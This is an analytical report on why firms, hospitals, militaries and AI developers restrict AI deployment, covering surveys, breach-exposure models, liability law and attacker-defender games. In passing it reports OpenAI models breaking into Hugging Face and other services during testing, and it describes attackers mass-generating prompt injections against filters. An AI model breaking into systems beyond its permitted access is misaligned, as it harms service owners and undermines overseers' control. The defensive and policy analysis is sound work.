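The percentages differ so much mainly because they are shares of different groups of firms. Only 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI and still did not use it, and the 52.7% of those that cited privacy amount to about 6% of all EU firms. Among large EU firms, 55% already use AI and 9.3% cited privacy. If that 9.3% all come from the 45% that don't use AI, about a fifth of large firms without AI cited privacy, which is close to the North Carolina figure.

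For medium-sized firms without AI, the share is only about 11%. Large firms hold more records and have more to lose, which could explain the difference. They are also more likely to have considered AI seriously enough to form an objection. Despite their exposure, large firms have adopted AI faster than small ones. AI World finds that the gap in use between large and small EU firms grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025.

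Eurostat's wording on privacy covers any violation of data protection, so firms that cite this concern are not always worried about breaches. A firm can break the law by feeding customer records to an AI service, even if no attacker is involved. The survey also misses partial withholding. A firm that lets an agent see a calendar but not its client files counts as a user, so Eurostat doesn't ask why it withheld the files. The figures exclude the financial sector, one of the two industries that refuse the frontier system in Choi's example.

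One change in the Eurostat data does fit Choi's argument. Among firms that had considered AI, the share citing data protection rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025, while the share calling AI not useful fell from 20.7% to 17.8%. This is what we would expect if better AI brings both larger benefits and more exposure. But AI Council at BCCI cautions that two observations are too few to establish a trend, and public discussion of privacy law could have had the same effect.

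Many firms that adopt AI make only limited use of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 US businesses, roughly 10% of those contacted. About 18% used AI, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Among UK businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from around 12% in late 2023 to around 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). But the businesses using AI had an average of only 1.6 types of AI technology, up from 1.4, and just 10% described their use as extensive.

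Firms' own explanations for such shallow use suggest causes other than a large security discount. In the ONS survey, 41% of businesses reported no barriers to adoption. The rest mostly cited a lack of expertise or the cost, and seldom regulation or employee concerns. In earlier ONS work, many firms had trouble identifying a use for AI.

Agents need more authority than other AI tools, so low use of agents would be stronger evidence that firms hold back than low use of AI in general. A UK government survey of 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 found that agents were the least used type of AI, while 85% of AI users had tools for processing or generating text, according to Technopolis Group, which conducted the research with IFF Research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned the survey to learn what holds businesses back, and *AI Adoption Research* is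 the official report. However, agents were also the newest type of AI on the list, so firms may not have adopted them yet for that reason.

None of these figures shows deployment falling because AI became more capable. British use nearly tripled over almost three years in which AI improved rapidly. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts U.S. use at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, with 20% to 23% of businesses expecting to use AI within six months.

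A national average could still hide a fall in AI use in a few industries with high breach losses, such as finance. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that very large finance firms are among the heaviest users, along with very large firms in information and professional services, at 50% to 60%. This does not refute Choi, because banks have a lot of paperwork that AI can do, so they may use it heavily but much less than they would without cyber risk.

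### Decisions by named organizations

Individual decisions can reveal more about motives. Nationwide Children's Hospital fits Choi's account best. It delayed its Copilot and ChatGPT connectors, which were available and would have made the assistants more useful, because they could reach file shares it was still securing.

City of Hope replaced its commercial documentation tool with one of its own, which meant giving up little capability unless the replacement was much weaker. Monument Health blocked OpenEvidence because staff might send patient data out, which could happen without an attacker taking over anything. All three hospitals objected to how a tool would handle data, and they could have raised the same objection to a less capable tool.

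### Stronger and easier to cripple

Armed forces faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider describes it as a capability/vulnerability paradox. Digital technology makes a force more effective but also easier to cripple as the force comes to depend on it.

Schneider illustrates this with the radar that guides a surface-to-air missile. An analogue radar is hard to read, needs a highly trained crew and can accept only a few targets from headquarters. A digital upgrade lets it follow more targets and counter jamming automatically. For the SA-3, a Soviet-designed missile, the advertised chance of destroying a target rises from 0.5 to between 0.72 and 0.99. But the upgraded radar relies on networks, software and outsourced hardware that an enemy can attack. The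 crew may also lose the skill to recognize false information and override it. Syria's air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft entered the country in 2007, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut them down.

The attacker in this example only needs to switch the radar off, not copy it or use it against its owner. The damage then depends on how well the force can fight without it. Schneider calls a force "digitally enabled" if it uses networks to fight better but can manage without them, and "digitally dependent" if it has kept no other way to fight.

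She saw the United States moving towards dependence. Its F-35 fighter combines data from its own sensors and from elsewhere, and a networked computer system, ALIS, tracks the aircraft's maintenance in place of paper logs. A US Navy team testing ALIS broke in undetected. An enemy who did the same could ground a fleet of F-35s if their crews had no manual backup. The Air Force also depended on a link to its intelligence centres, which could analyse images and signals while the aircraft that had collected them were still flying. If an enemy cut that link, the crews would have to land and upload the data at their base.

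Dependence on networks can also make war more likely. In a crisis, the weaker side has a reason to attack the stronger side's networks first, because it cannot win while they work. The stronger side knows this and has a reason to strike before it loses them. Much of the harm from such a war would fall on other countries, so a military that considers only its own losses may become too dependent.

Schneider therefore argues that a country can either rely fully on digital warfare and accept the vulnerability, or give up some capability to keep fallbacks. She favours fallbacks, such as equipment that also works manually and crews who practise with their data links off. Maintaining the old equipment is expensive, and troops who train on manual procedures have less time to master the digital ones. In 2016 she thought existing technology could not produce a force with both high capability and low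 vulnerability. Her best case was a force of medium capability that could survive the loss of its networks.

A fallback lowers Choi's λ because each successful attack does less harm. A military with good fallbacks could use more advanced systems, or use them more widely, than one without. Keeping a fallback is a different kind of restraint from leaving a system in storage, because the military deploys the system but refuses to rely on it completely.

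The paper offers little evidence that states show such restraint. Schneider writes that the few states without digital weapons, such as Cuba and Zimbabwe, mostly lack the money or the need for them. The US nuclear command system still used floppy disks in 2016, which made it harder to hack. But government auditors called for upgrades, so the protection looks more like a side effect of delay than a policy.

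### AI chatbots on American military networks

American armed forces have blocked AI tools over security several times. In 2023 the US Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using ChatGPT and other language models on official computers. CoinGeek's *US Space Force bans generative AI tools to prevent data leaks* reports that it feared sensitive data would leak. The ban covered all such models regardless of capability, so it reflected caution about the technology as a whole.

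A better-documented case is the Army's decision in April 2025 to block NIPRGPT, an Air Force chatbot. The Air Force Research Laboratory had launched it in June 2024 for unclassified work, so that personnel would not put sensitive data into unapproved tools. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports 700,000 users across the Pentagon over its lifetime. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirms that the chatbot had an authority to operate, the approval that software needs to run on a government network. The Army rejected that approval, which commanders of other networks are allowed to do.

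Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology official who made the decision, gives his reasons in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Army Blocks Air Force's AI Program Over Data Security Concerns*. An Army study had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk, and the rules on NIPRGPT's home page were confusing. Chiulli thought clearer rules would not be enough, because soldiers use any useful website they can reach. The second-largest reason was cost, since NIPRGPT was free to its users but the Air Force could stop paying for it at any time. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, stressed to Breaking Defense (2025) that the Army also had legal duties to preserve records and answer Freedom of Information Act requests.

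Within weeks the Army had its own platform, built on Ask Sage, a commercial product. It offered several commercial models and checked each user's permissions before giving access to data. Ask Sage was also cleared for secret and top secret information, whereas NIPRGPT was only for unclassified work. The Army therefore gave up little or no capability. It moved its staff to a platform whose tighter controls let them use AI with more sensitive data. This is nearly the opposite of the sandboxing trap, in which a firm keeps an old system because it cannot afford to contain the new one.

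The rest of the Pentagon soon expanded its use of AI much further. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with a version of Google's Gemini as the first model. NIPRGPT shut down that month to make way for it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. On launch day, staff saw the message "I want YOU to use AI" on their screens, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports almost 1.7 million users by early July, more than half of those eligible.

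ChatGPT took longer to arrive on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the plan on 9 February. In mid-June, OpenAI expected a launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT, along with Grok, on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. The Pentagon therefore kept a leading model off the platform for more than half a year, at least partly for security reasons. This restraint was mild, since staff could use Gemini in the meantime, and some of the delay may have come from contracts and software integration.

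The Pentagon also limited what the new models could reach. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that they are approved for use with sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT started with basic functions such as chat and file handling, and the Pentagon planned to add others over time. Typical work includes filling out travel forms. An official told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed", but it expanded the number of users faster than the authority exposure of each model. Choi's basic model has a single measure of deployment, so it cannot separate the number of users from authority exposure.

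Security reasons given by officials also deserve some scrutiny. In August 2026, a federal judge found that the Pentagon had no basis for the "supply-chain risk" label it gave Anthropic during a dispute over contract terms.

### Weapons kept away from the front

The clearest modern cases of holding back technology for fear of capture involve weapons rather than AI. In January 2023 the British defence ministry judged that Russia was using the Su-57, its most advanced fighter, against Ukraine only to launch long-range missiles from Russian airspace. The ministry thought Russia wanted to avoid losing one over Ukraine because the loss would compromise sensitive technology, damage Russia's reputation and hurt exports.

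Russia had a more capable aircraft, the Su-57, and limited its use, so only the motive is in doubt. Losing sensitive technology counts as breach exposure, but embarrassment and lost sales do not, because they would follow even if the aircraft was completely destroyed and the enemy learned nothing. The assessment also came from a government that supports Ukraine. And because Russia had few Su-57s, it might have protected them simply because they were hard to replace.

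The United States faced a similar decision when Ukraine asked for Gray Eagle drones. Reuters reported in June 2022 that Washington had paused a planned sale of four drones because officials feared that Russia would capture their surveillance equipment. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials also feared the drones would escalate the war. By withholding the drones from an ally, the United States protected its technology, while Ukrainian troops bore most of the consequences of fighting without them.

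### Cost, poor returns and fear of blame

Organizations may also hold back for reasons unrelated to breaches, such as cost, though cost appears to matter less than privacy. Markeviciute finds that 5.5% of large EU firms cite cost as a reason for not using AI, compared with 9.3% for privacy. In North Carolina, Smith reports 7% for cost and 22% for privacy or security. British firms, however, report cost as one of their main barriers.

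Poor returns explain more of this restraint. Most North Carolina firms without plans for AI said it did not apply to their business, so better security would not lead them to adopt it. Reliability is harder to separate from security, because giving an agent less access is a precaution against both kinds of failure. A manager who limits access may be worried both that the agent will delete the wrong file and that attackers will hijack it.

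Managers may also fear blame for a rare failure. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, show how this fear could lead a hospital to reject an AI system that would help its patients. They compare each decision made with AI to the one the same person would have made without it. If AI leads a radiologist to miss a cancer they would otherwise have found, the error is a "counterfactual miss", and colleagues and lawyers will ask why the radiologist trusted the AI.

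In their model, the decision maker's expected payoff from using AI is

Σ p·U + Σ p·d·C

where the sums run over all possible outcomes. For each outcome, p is its probability and U is its ordinary value to the hospital. C is the extra credit or blame if AI changed the decision, and d is the chance that anyone discovers this.

In their invented example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Radiologists miss 55 of these cancers when working alone and 40 when using AI. The AI helps them find 25 cancers they would have missed, but it also leads them to miss 10 they would have found. It also reduces false alarms from 180 to 160. Counting only ordinary values, such as −10 for a missed cancer and 2 for a detected one, the hospital's average payoff per patient rises from 0.18 without AI to 0.40 with it.

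Accounting for blame reverses the result. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers discover 80% of the misses caused by AI, because a missed cancer usually leads to an inquiry, and that each discovered miss lowers the hospital's payoff by a further 30. They assume that credit for a cancer found thanks to AI adds 5, but that people notice only 1% of these cases, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. After smaller adjustments for false alarms and correct negative results, the payoff from using AI falls to about 0.15. The hospital gets 0.18 without AI, so it does better by refusing the system, even though its patients would be better off with it.

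The result is sensitive to the numbers. The hospital would use the AI if the extra blame for each discovered miss were 26 instead of 30, or if the hospital documented about 24% of the cancers the AI helped find instead of 1%. A hospital with this problem could therefore address it by tracking the AI's successes.

Lehner and Yeo's real-world example is Cruise, the self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023 a study found that its cars in San Francisco caused 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended the company's permits, GM took the taxis off the road everywhere, and about a year later it stopped funding them. Lehner and Yeo argue that one error no human driver would have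 made outweighed the overall safety record. But the accident was not the only reason. The state regulator also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, and GM cited the cost of the business and growing competition when it withdrew.

A breach through an agent easily attracts this kind of blame because it is rare and investigators can often trace how the intruder got in, while the hours the agent saved are spread over many departments. Some of the restraint that Apono's respondents attributed to security could therefore come from managers protecting themselves because they would have to answer for a breach. Such managers would hold back more than the firm's expected losses justify, whereas Choi's firm weighs those losses correctly.

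Fear of blame could lead organizations to deploy AI less as it improves. Lehner and Yeo find that the conditions where AI helps most are sometimes also the worst for the person who decides to use it. An AI that detects different things from a radiologist can correct many of the radiologist's errors, but each disagreement could also lead the radiologist to abandon a correct diagnosis. If a hospital responded by using such an AI less, its deployment would resemble the falling part of Choi's curve, but without an attacker.

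## How restraint changes spending on safety

An organization may hold back an AI system while it works on its security, or to avoid doing that work. Choi separates spending on defence, which makes a breach less likely, from spending on containment, which lowers λ. How restraint affects this spending depends on whether the firm buys a new system and uses it narrowly or refuses to buy it.

### Narrow use and refusal

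When capability θ rises from 1 to 2, the hospital in Choi's example cuts deployment from 1.17 to 1.00. Its total spending on defence, which is deployment multiplied by defence per unit, rises from about 0.49 to 1.00. The hospital therefore both uses less AI and spends about twice as much on protecting it.

Choi notes that total defence can also fall as AI improves, because deployment may shrink faster than defence per unit grows. The formulas imply that if capability rises from 1.2 to 2.4, a firm with λ = 2.8 almost doubles its defence per unit, from 0.83 to 1.59, but cuts deployment from 0.53 to 0.22, so its total spending on defence falls from 0.44 to 0.34. A regulator who looked only at total spending would wrongly conclude that the firm had become less careful.

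If the hospital refuses the frontier system and keeps the old one at θ = 0.5, it spends nothing on AI-specific defence, whereas it would have spent 1.00 defending the frontier system. It still pays for its ordinary security.

Both firms still have lower expected breach losses when they refuse the upgrade and spend nothing on defence than when they accept it and defend it as well as is profitable. By Choi's formulas, the hospital's expected loss is 1.50 with the undefended old system and 2.00 with the defended frontier one, while the financial firm's is 1.17 with the old system and 2.91 with the frontier one.

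### Who gains from better containment

A small cut in λ raises profit at a rate of α\*θ if the firm spends nothing on defence, and α\*√(θ/λ) if it does. The table applies these formulas to Choi's four industries, each using the system it prefers. Choi does not report the figures in the last column.

| Industry | λ | Preferred system | AI-specific defence | Gain per unit cut in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
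| Retail | 0.71 | Frontier | 0.5 | 4.39 |
| Industrial | 1.14 | Frontier | 1.0 | 2.62 |
| Financial services | 1.25 | Old | 0 | 0.94 |
| Health care | 2.00 | Old | 0 | 0.75 |

Firms with the worst containment gain the least from a small improvement because they use a weak system, so better containment protects less. Using a weaker system than the frontier one reduces the financial firm's gain per unit cut in λ from about 2.32 to 0.94, which weakens its incentive to fix the containment problem that led it to hold back.

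A larger improvement is worth more because it can make the upgrade profitable. With Choi's other assumptions unchanged, a firm switches to the frontier system once λ falls below about 1.20. The financial firm would need to cut λ by only 4%, and the hospital by 40%. If each cuts λ by 0.25, the financial firm upgrades and gains 0.60, compared with 0.24 if the frontier system did not exist. The hospital keeps its old system and gains 0.20.

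A firm therefore has a strong reason to invest in containment if it is just above the threshold, but little reason if it is far above. Nationwide Children's Hospital, which kept working on security while its AI connectors were on hold, behaved like a firm near the threshold. A hospital with decades of poorly separated systems might reasonably conclude that the same work would never pay for itself.

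### Rational security debt

Even a firm that would gain from better containment may stop well short of fixing the problem, leaving what Choi calls "rational security debt". In an extension of the model, a firm can cut λ by I at a cost of kI²/2, where k measures how hard the organization is to change. The cost rises steeply because the easy changes come first. A hospital can delete unused accounts in a week, but separating its billing system from its patient records may mean rebuilding both.

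The firm keeps cutting λ until the next cut would cost as much as it saves. If k is high enough, a firm that starts in the range where better AI reduces deployment stays there, even though it gains from every cut it makes.

Choi gives no numerical example, but the formulas show that the result can change abruptly. If k is 20, the financial firm does best by cutting λ from 1.25 to about 1.12 and buying the frontier system. If k is 50, cutting λ is two and a half times as costly, and the upgrade no longer justifies the work. The firm keeps the old system and cuts λ only to about 1.23, about one seventh of the improvement it makes when k is 20.

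These calculations cover a single period, so they probably overstate the debt. Containment is worth more with better AI. At θ = 5, the financial firm would gain 6.0 per unit cut in λ, more than six times what it gains with its old system. If it expected to buy such a system within a few years, it would have good reason to rebuild its network now. If it did nothing, short-sighted management would be at least as plausible an explanation as rational debt.

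Choi argues that governments should require or subsidize containment, for example through rules on network segmentation and least-privilege access. A general requirement to spend more on security might only raise defence and leave λ unchanged. This is a good argument if the aim is to make capable AI usable, but a spending requirement could still protect outsiders. For the financial firm with its old system, the first unit of defence saves the firm only about 0.63, so it doesn't spend. If a breach hurts outsiders as much as it hurts the firm, the same unit saves 1.25 in total, more than it costs.

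### Restraint that is still too small

Choi represents harm to outsiders in the model as a multiple, e, of the firm's own loss. For financial services, Choi sets e to 1, so customers and business partners together lose as much as the firm.

Without cyber risk, the financial firm would deploy 4.00 units of the frontier system. Its own potential losses lead it to deploy only 1.84, but that is still far more than the 0.26 a regulator would choose if it counted everyone's losses and could control only deployment. A planner who could also set the firm's defence would allow about 0.53, because better protection makes each unit of deployment less harmful. The regulator can't improve the firm's defences, so it has to restrict deployment further.

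The firm and the regulator can disagree about whether deployment should rise or fall as models improve. The financial firm's deployment falls until θ = 1.25 and then rises, but the regulator would want it to keep falling until θ reaches about 2.81. At θ = 2, a better model therefore leads the firm to expand deployment when the regulator would want it to cut back.

In Choi's example, the financial firm refuses the frontier system and deploys 1.88 of the old one. The regulator would choose 1.25, so the firm still deploys too much, but by a smaller margin. The industrial firm is more worrying because it accepts the upgrade, even though Choi's formulas, with e set to 0.5, imply that society would be better off if it kept the old system. For health care, Choi sets e to 1.5, and the regulator would then allow neither system.

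The model's ban on even a weak hospital AI is hard to accept. That result depends partly on values of e that Choi chose as illustrations and did not estimate, and partly on the omission of benefits to outsiders, such as earlier diagnosis for patients. If those benefits exceeded about 1.58 per unit of the frontier system that the financial firm deployed, the firm's restraint would be too strong instead of too weak. For comparison, Choi assumes that the system's capability is worth 2.00 per unit to the firm itself. Hospitals may well provide outside benefits on that scale, but a bank's internal agents seem less likely to.

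### What liability changes

Liability law can make a firm account for the harm it does to others. In Shavell's analysis, strict liability does this by making injurers pay for every accident they cause. Under a negligence rule, only careless injurers pay, so the level of activity remains too high.

Choi does not model liability rules, but the two analyses are compatible. The table applies each rule to the financial firm using the frontier system, with e = 1. Under the negligence rule here, a firm owes outsiders nothing if it provides at least the defence per unit that a planner would choose.

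| Rule | Deployment | Defence per unit | Total defence | Expected harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | 1.84 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 2.91 |
| Negligence | 1.65 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| Strict liability | 0.53 | 1.24 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Limit on deployment only | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

A negligence rule leads to the largest security budget, but outsiders still face three times as much expected harm as under strict liability. The firm protects each agent equally well under both rules, but it runs about three times as many agents under negligence. The limit on deployment leads to the least harm and the least spending on defence, but it gives up most of the benefits of AI.

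Courts could in theory correct this by asking whether a firm should have used so much AI. Shavell suggests that they rarely examine activity levels because they would struggle to determine the right level or measure the actual one. They have the same difficulty with any precaution they can't easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. A court could probably find out whether a hospital had an access policy for its AI agents, but it would have more trouble finding out how carefully staff read the agents' activity logs each week.

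Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the argument to AI developers. A court in a negligence case would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to train and deploy a poorly understood system at all. A developer could then take every customary precaution, release a dangerous model and owe nothing when someone misused it. Under strict liability, that developer would have a financial reason to consider not releasing the model.

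In negligence cases, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to Lawfare. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, though most such measures remain voluntary. These frameworks could gradually become the standard of care. That would give developers a reason to follow common practices, but also a reason to avoid setting their own standards too high.

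Market pressure can reduce activity even without strict liability if the victims are customers who understand the risk. In Shavell's example, diners who know how often restaurant food makes people ill eat out less, so restaurants serve the right number of meals. Patients seldom know which of a hospital's systems could open their records, and they can't easily choose another hospital on that basis. Business partners may be better placed because they can demand security audits before connecting their networks.

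American courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is an error. This requirement would make it particularly hard to apply strict liability to AI agents as they become widely used, even though wide use is what makes the level of activity important.

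After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and other services during testing, Porcaro (2026) called for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. The company hosting a model and the company using it could each be liable for the full harm, and courts would no longer have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a fast-moving field. But Porcaro acknowledges that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage, and that judges would have to extend it to cover stolen data.

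### When the firm cannot pay

Strict liability works only if the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. A company that has $10 million and could cause $100 million of harm can lose only $10 million, so it will choose its precautions as though the accident were one tenth as bad. Such parties also engage in the risky activity too often (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*).

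If the financial firm in the table could pay for only half of the harm to outsiders, it would deploy 1.13 instead of 0.53 under strict liability. Expected harm to outsiders would then rise from 0.59 to about 1.45.

A lack of assets weakens a firm's safety incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that meets the standard owes outsiders nothing, while one that falls slightly short could lose everything it has. On the same assumptions, the financial firm would still meet the standard if it could pay for as little as an eighth of the outside harm. If it could pay for less than about a third, outsiders would suffer less under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability therefore suits a large bank or technology company better than a start-up with few assets.

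Governments can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell warns that an asset requirement can shut out small firms whose activities are worth more than the harm they cause. Compulsory insurance avoids some of this problem, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. If so, the insurer can charge less for better precautions, which gives the firm a reason to take care that it would otherwise lack. If not, the premium stays the same whatever the firm does, and full cover removes the firm's incentive to be careful.

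An insurer that priced coverage for AI agents by the vendor's name or a benchmark score would charge a careful hospital and a careless one the same. To reward restraint, the insurer would need to see records of each agent's permissions and check them again whenever the hospital changed them. A hospital that withheld an agent's access to psychiatric notes could then earn a lower premium for doing so.

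Liability may do little to encourage spending on safety when the potential losses are very large. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably would come from disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, also describes failures too large for any insurer to absorb, and proposes strict liability for developers. But if nobody could pay the damages, the threat of a lawsuit adds little to the threat of bankruptcy the developer already faces.

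Some supporters of liability would award extra damages after smaller accidents, to charge developers in advance for the risk of disasters too large for any court to compensate. American law makes this difficult because punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct. Limits on deployment have an advantage over liability for the largest risks, because they apply before the harm occurs and do not depend on what the developer can pay afterwards.

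### When defence deters attackers

Real attackers, unlike the passive attacker in Choi's model, may give up on a well-defended target or invest in better attacks. Two models published in 2026 include these responses.

In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a defender and an attacker race to find the same flaw. A Stackelberg model is one in which one side moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The defender first chooses how fast it will discover flaws, m, and how fast it will repair a successful breach, u. The attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up entirely when

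m × u ≥ vr/c

where v is what a working attack earns per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is what a unit of search costs.

The defender can therefore deter attacks by discovering flaws sooner or by ending breaches faster. AI that makes attacks cheaper lowers c and raises the level of defence needed. If c halves, the product of the discovery rate and the rate of ending breaches has to double.

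Modest defences can make the attacker try harder. In the paper's illustrative setting, v is 4 and r, c and u are all 1. The formulas imply that when the defender raises its discovery rate from 0.25 to 1, the attacker increases its effort from 0.75 to 1, because it now has to search faster to win. The chance of a breach still falls from 75% to 50%. If the defender raises the rate to 4, the attacker stops. So if attempted attacks increase after a hospital improves its security, the improvement may still have reduced the chance of a breach.

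Restraint can deter an attack without more spending on defence. Suppose the hospital reduces its agent's authority exposure by limiting its access, so that a hijacked agent is worth only 1 to an attacker instead of 4. The threshold falls from 4 to 1, and the defender's existing rates of 1 and 1 are now enough to deter the attack without a fourfold improvement in security.

Full deterrence may cost more than it is worth. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, the defender pays for some extra discovery and some faster repair but accepts a one-in-three chance of a breach. The expected time under attack still falls from 0.50 to 0.20. They also find cases where faster repair shortens breaches without changing their likelihood, a benefit that a hospital would miss if it only counted breaches.

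### When defence feeds an arms race

In *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026), unlike in Majumdar and Chavan's paper, the attacker can invest in AI that makes the defender's tools less effective, for example by learning to evade a detection system. The more the defender relies on such tools, the more the attacker gains from learning to defeat them, so defence spending can encourage spending on attacks.

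As defences grow, the attacker at first invests more, because there is more to evade, but may later cut back, because even a successful evasion leaves too much defence in place. If the attacker's AI wears defences down slowly, the defender can make AI attacks unprofitable at a moderate cost. If it wears them down quickly, both sides end up spending heavily. Bono shows that under certain conditions the contest has a single stable outcome, so a defender that starts late still reaches it but suffers more breaches on the way.

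Limiting an AI agent's access should protect better against repeated attacks than a filter does. An attacker can use AI to write thousands of prompt injections until one gets past a filter, but no wording will make an agent reveal a password it never had. The attacker could still look for flaws in the software that enforces the limit. Even so, withheld access gives the attacker's AI less to learn from than a filter would, which makes restraint more attractive when attackers adapt quickly.

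Restraint also gives attackers fewer entry points. Bono compares how much one unit of attack raises the chance of a breach with how much one unit of defence lowers it. If an organization has ten entry points, a fixed capacity for monitoring and no way to connect warnings from different points, the starting ratio is ten times worse for the defender than with one entry point. If a warning at any entry point fully informs the defence of all the others, the ratio is the same as with one. A hospital can therefore improve its position by linking its monitoring systems or by connecting its agents to fewer systems, which may be much easier.

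If attackers choose targets by expected value, a hospital that improves its security may also divert them to the clinic next door. Bono argues that firms then spend too much on their own defences, partly to avoid being the most attractive target, and too little on sharing information about attacks. This argument rests on the logic of the model and has not been proven for the case of many defenders.

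Bono's claim and Choi's view that firms protect themselves too little can both be true because they concern different outsiders. The hospital's defence helps its patients and the partners connected to its network, but it may hurt other hospitals if attackers target them instead. Better private defence is most clearly good for society when a breach would spread widely and attackers have few similar targets. The same applies to withholding an agent, which can also make a hospital a less attractive target than its neighbours.

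### Using a delay to find flaws

A firm that holds a system back can use the time to test it. Majumdar and Chavan assume a fixed list of N possible attacks, each with at least a probability ε of being found in every round of testing while it still works. They show that if the defender repairs each flaw it finds and the repairs last, the chance that any attack still works after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t.

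If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each has a 1% chance of being found per round, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none remains. If the attacks instead belong to ten families, each with a 1% chance of discovery per round, and finding one member lets the defender fix the whole family, about 530 rounds are enough. Repairs that address the cause of a problem can therefore shorten a delay considerably.

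Both assumptions about repairs can fail. A patch may block one wording but not a paraphrase, and later training can undo earlier safety work. The list of attacks also grows when a model can read longer documents or use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender can then eventually fix each attack yet remain vulnerable to another at every point in time, so a firm that waited for a completely safe system might never release one.

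Testers also miss some flaws that organizations discover only when real use causes harm. A hospital that keeps an agent out of use avoids that harm, but it doesn't learn about the flaws and can't report them to other hospitals. A limited trial on low-risk work, with people assigned to look for failures, would preserve some of that learning while keeping the agent away from the most important records.

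## AI developers that hold back their strongest models

In February 2019 OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but withheld the largest, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It used the delay to look for problems, and gave a few universities the larger versions early so that they could study misuse. OpenAI published the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller ones.

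OpenAI was guessing at the harm GPT-2 might do when it held the model back, but in 2026 developers began to withhold models because of dangerous abilities they had seen in tests.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, citing the risk to cybersecurity. The company said the model could find and exploit software flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers (Quartz, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. It was the company's first model card for a model it wasn't selling, and Anthropic announced no plans to sell this one.

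Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the first organizations to get access to the model, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to give the people who defend important software a head start. Anthropic's web page on this family of models, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists a later extension to about 150 more organizations. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 flaws before any public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

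The restriction partly ended after nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but it passed questions on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes with harmless requests. Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Barlow's *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (2026) reports that some early users called the release a "preview of AI inequality".

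Later in June, a US government export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw both versions, so the suspension is not an example of a developer's restraint. Schenck (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations after the government approved, and limited the later Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

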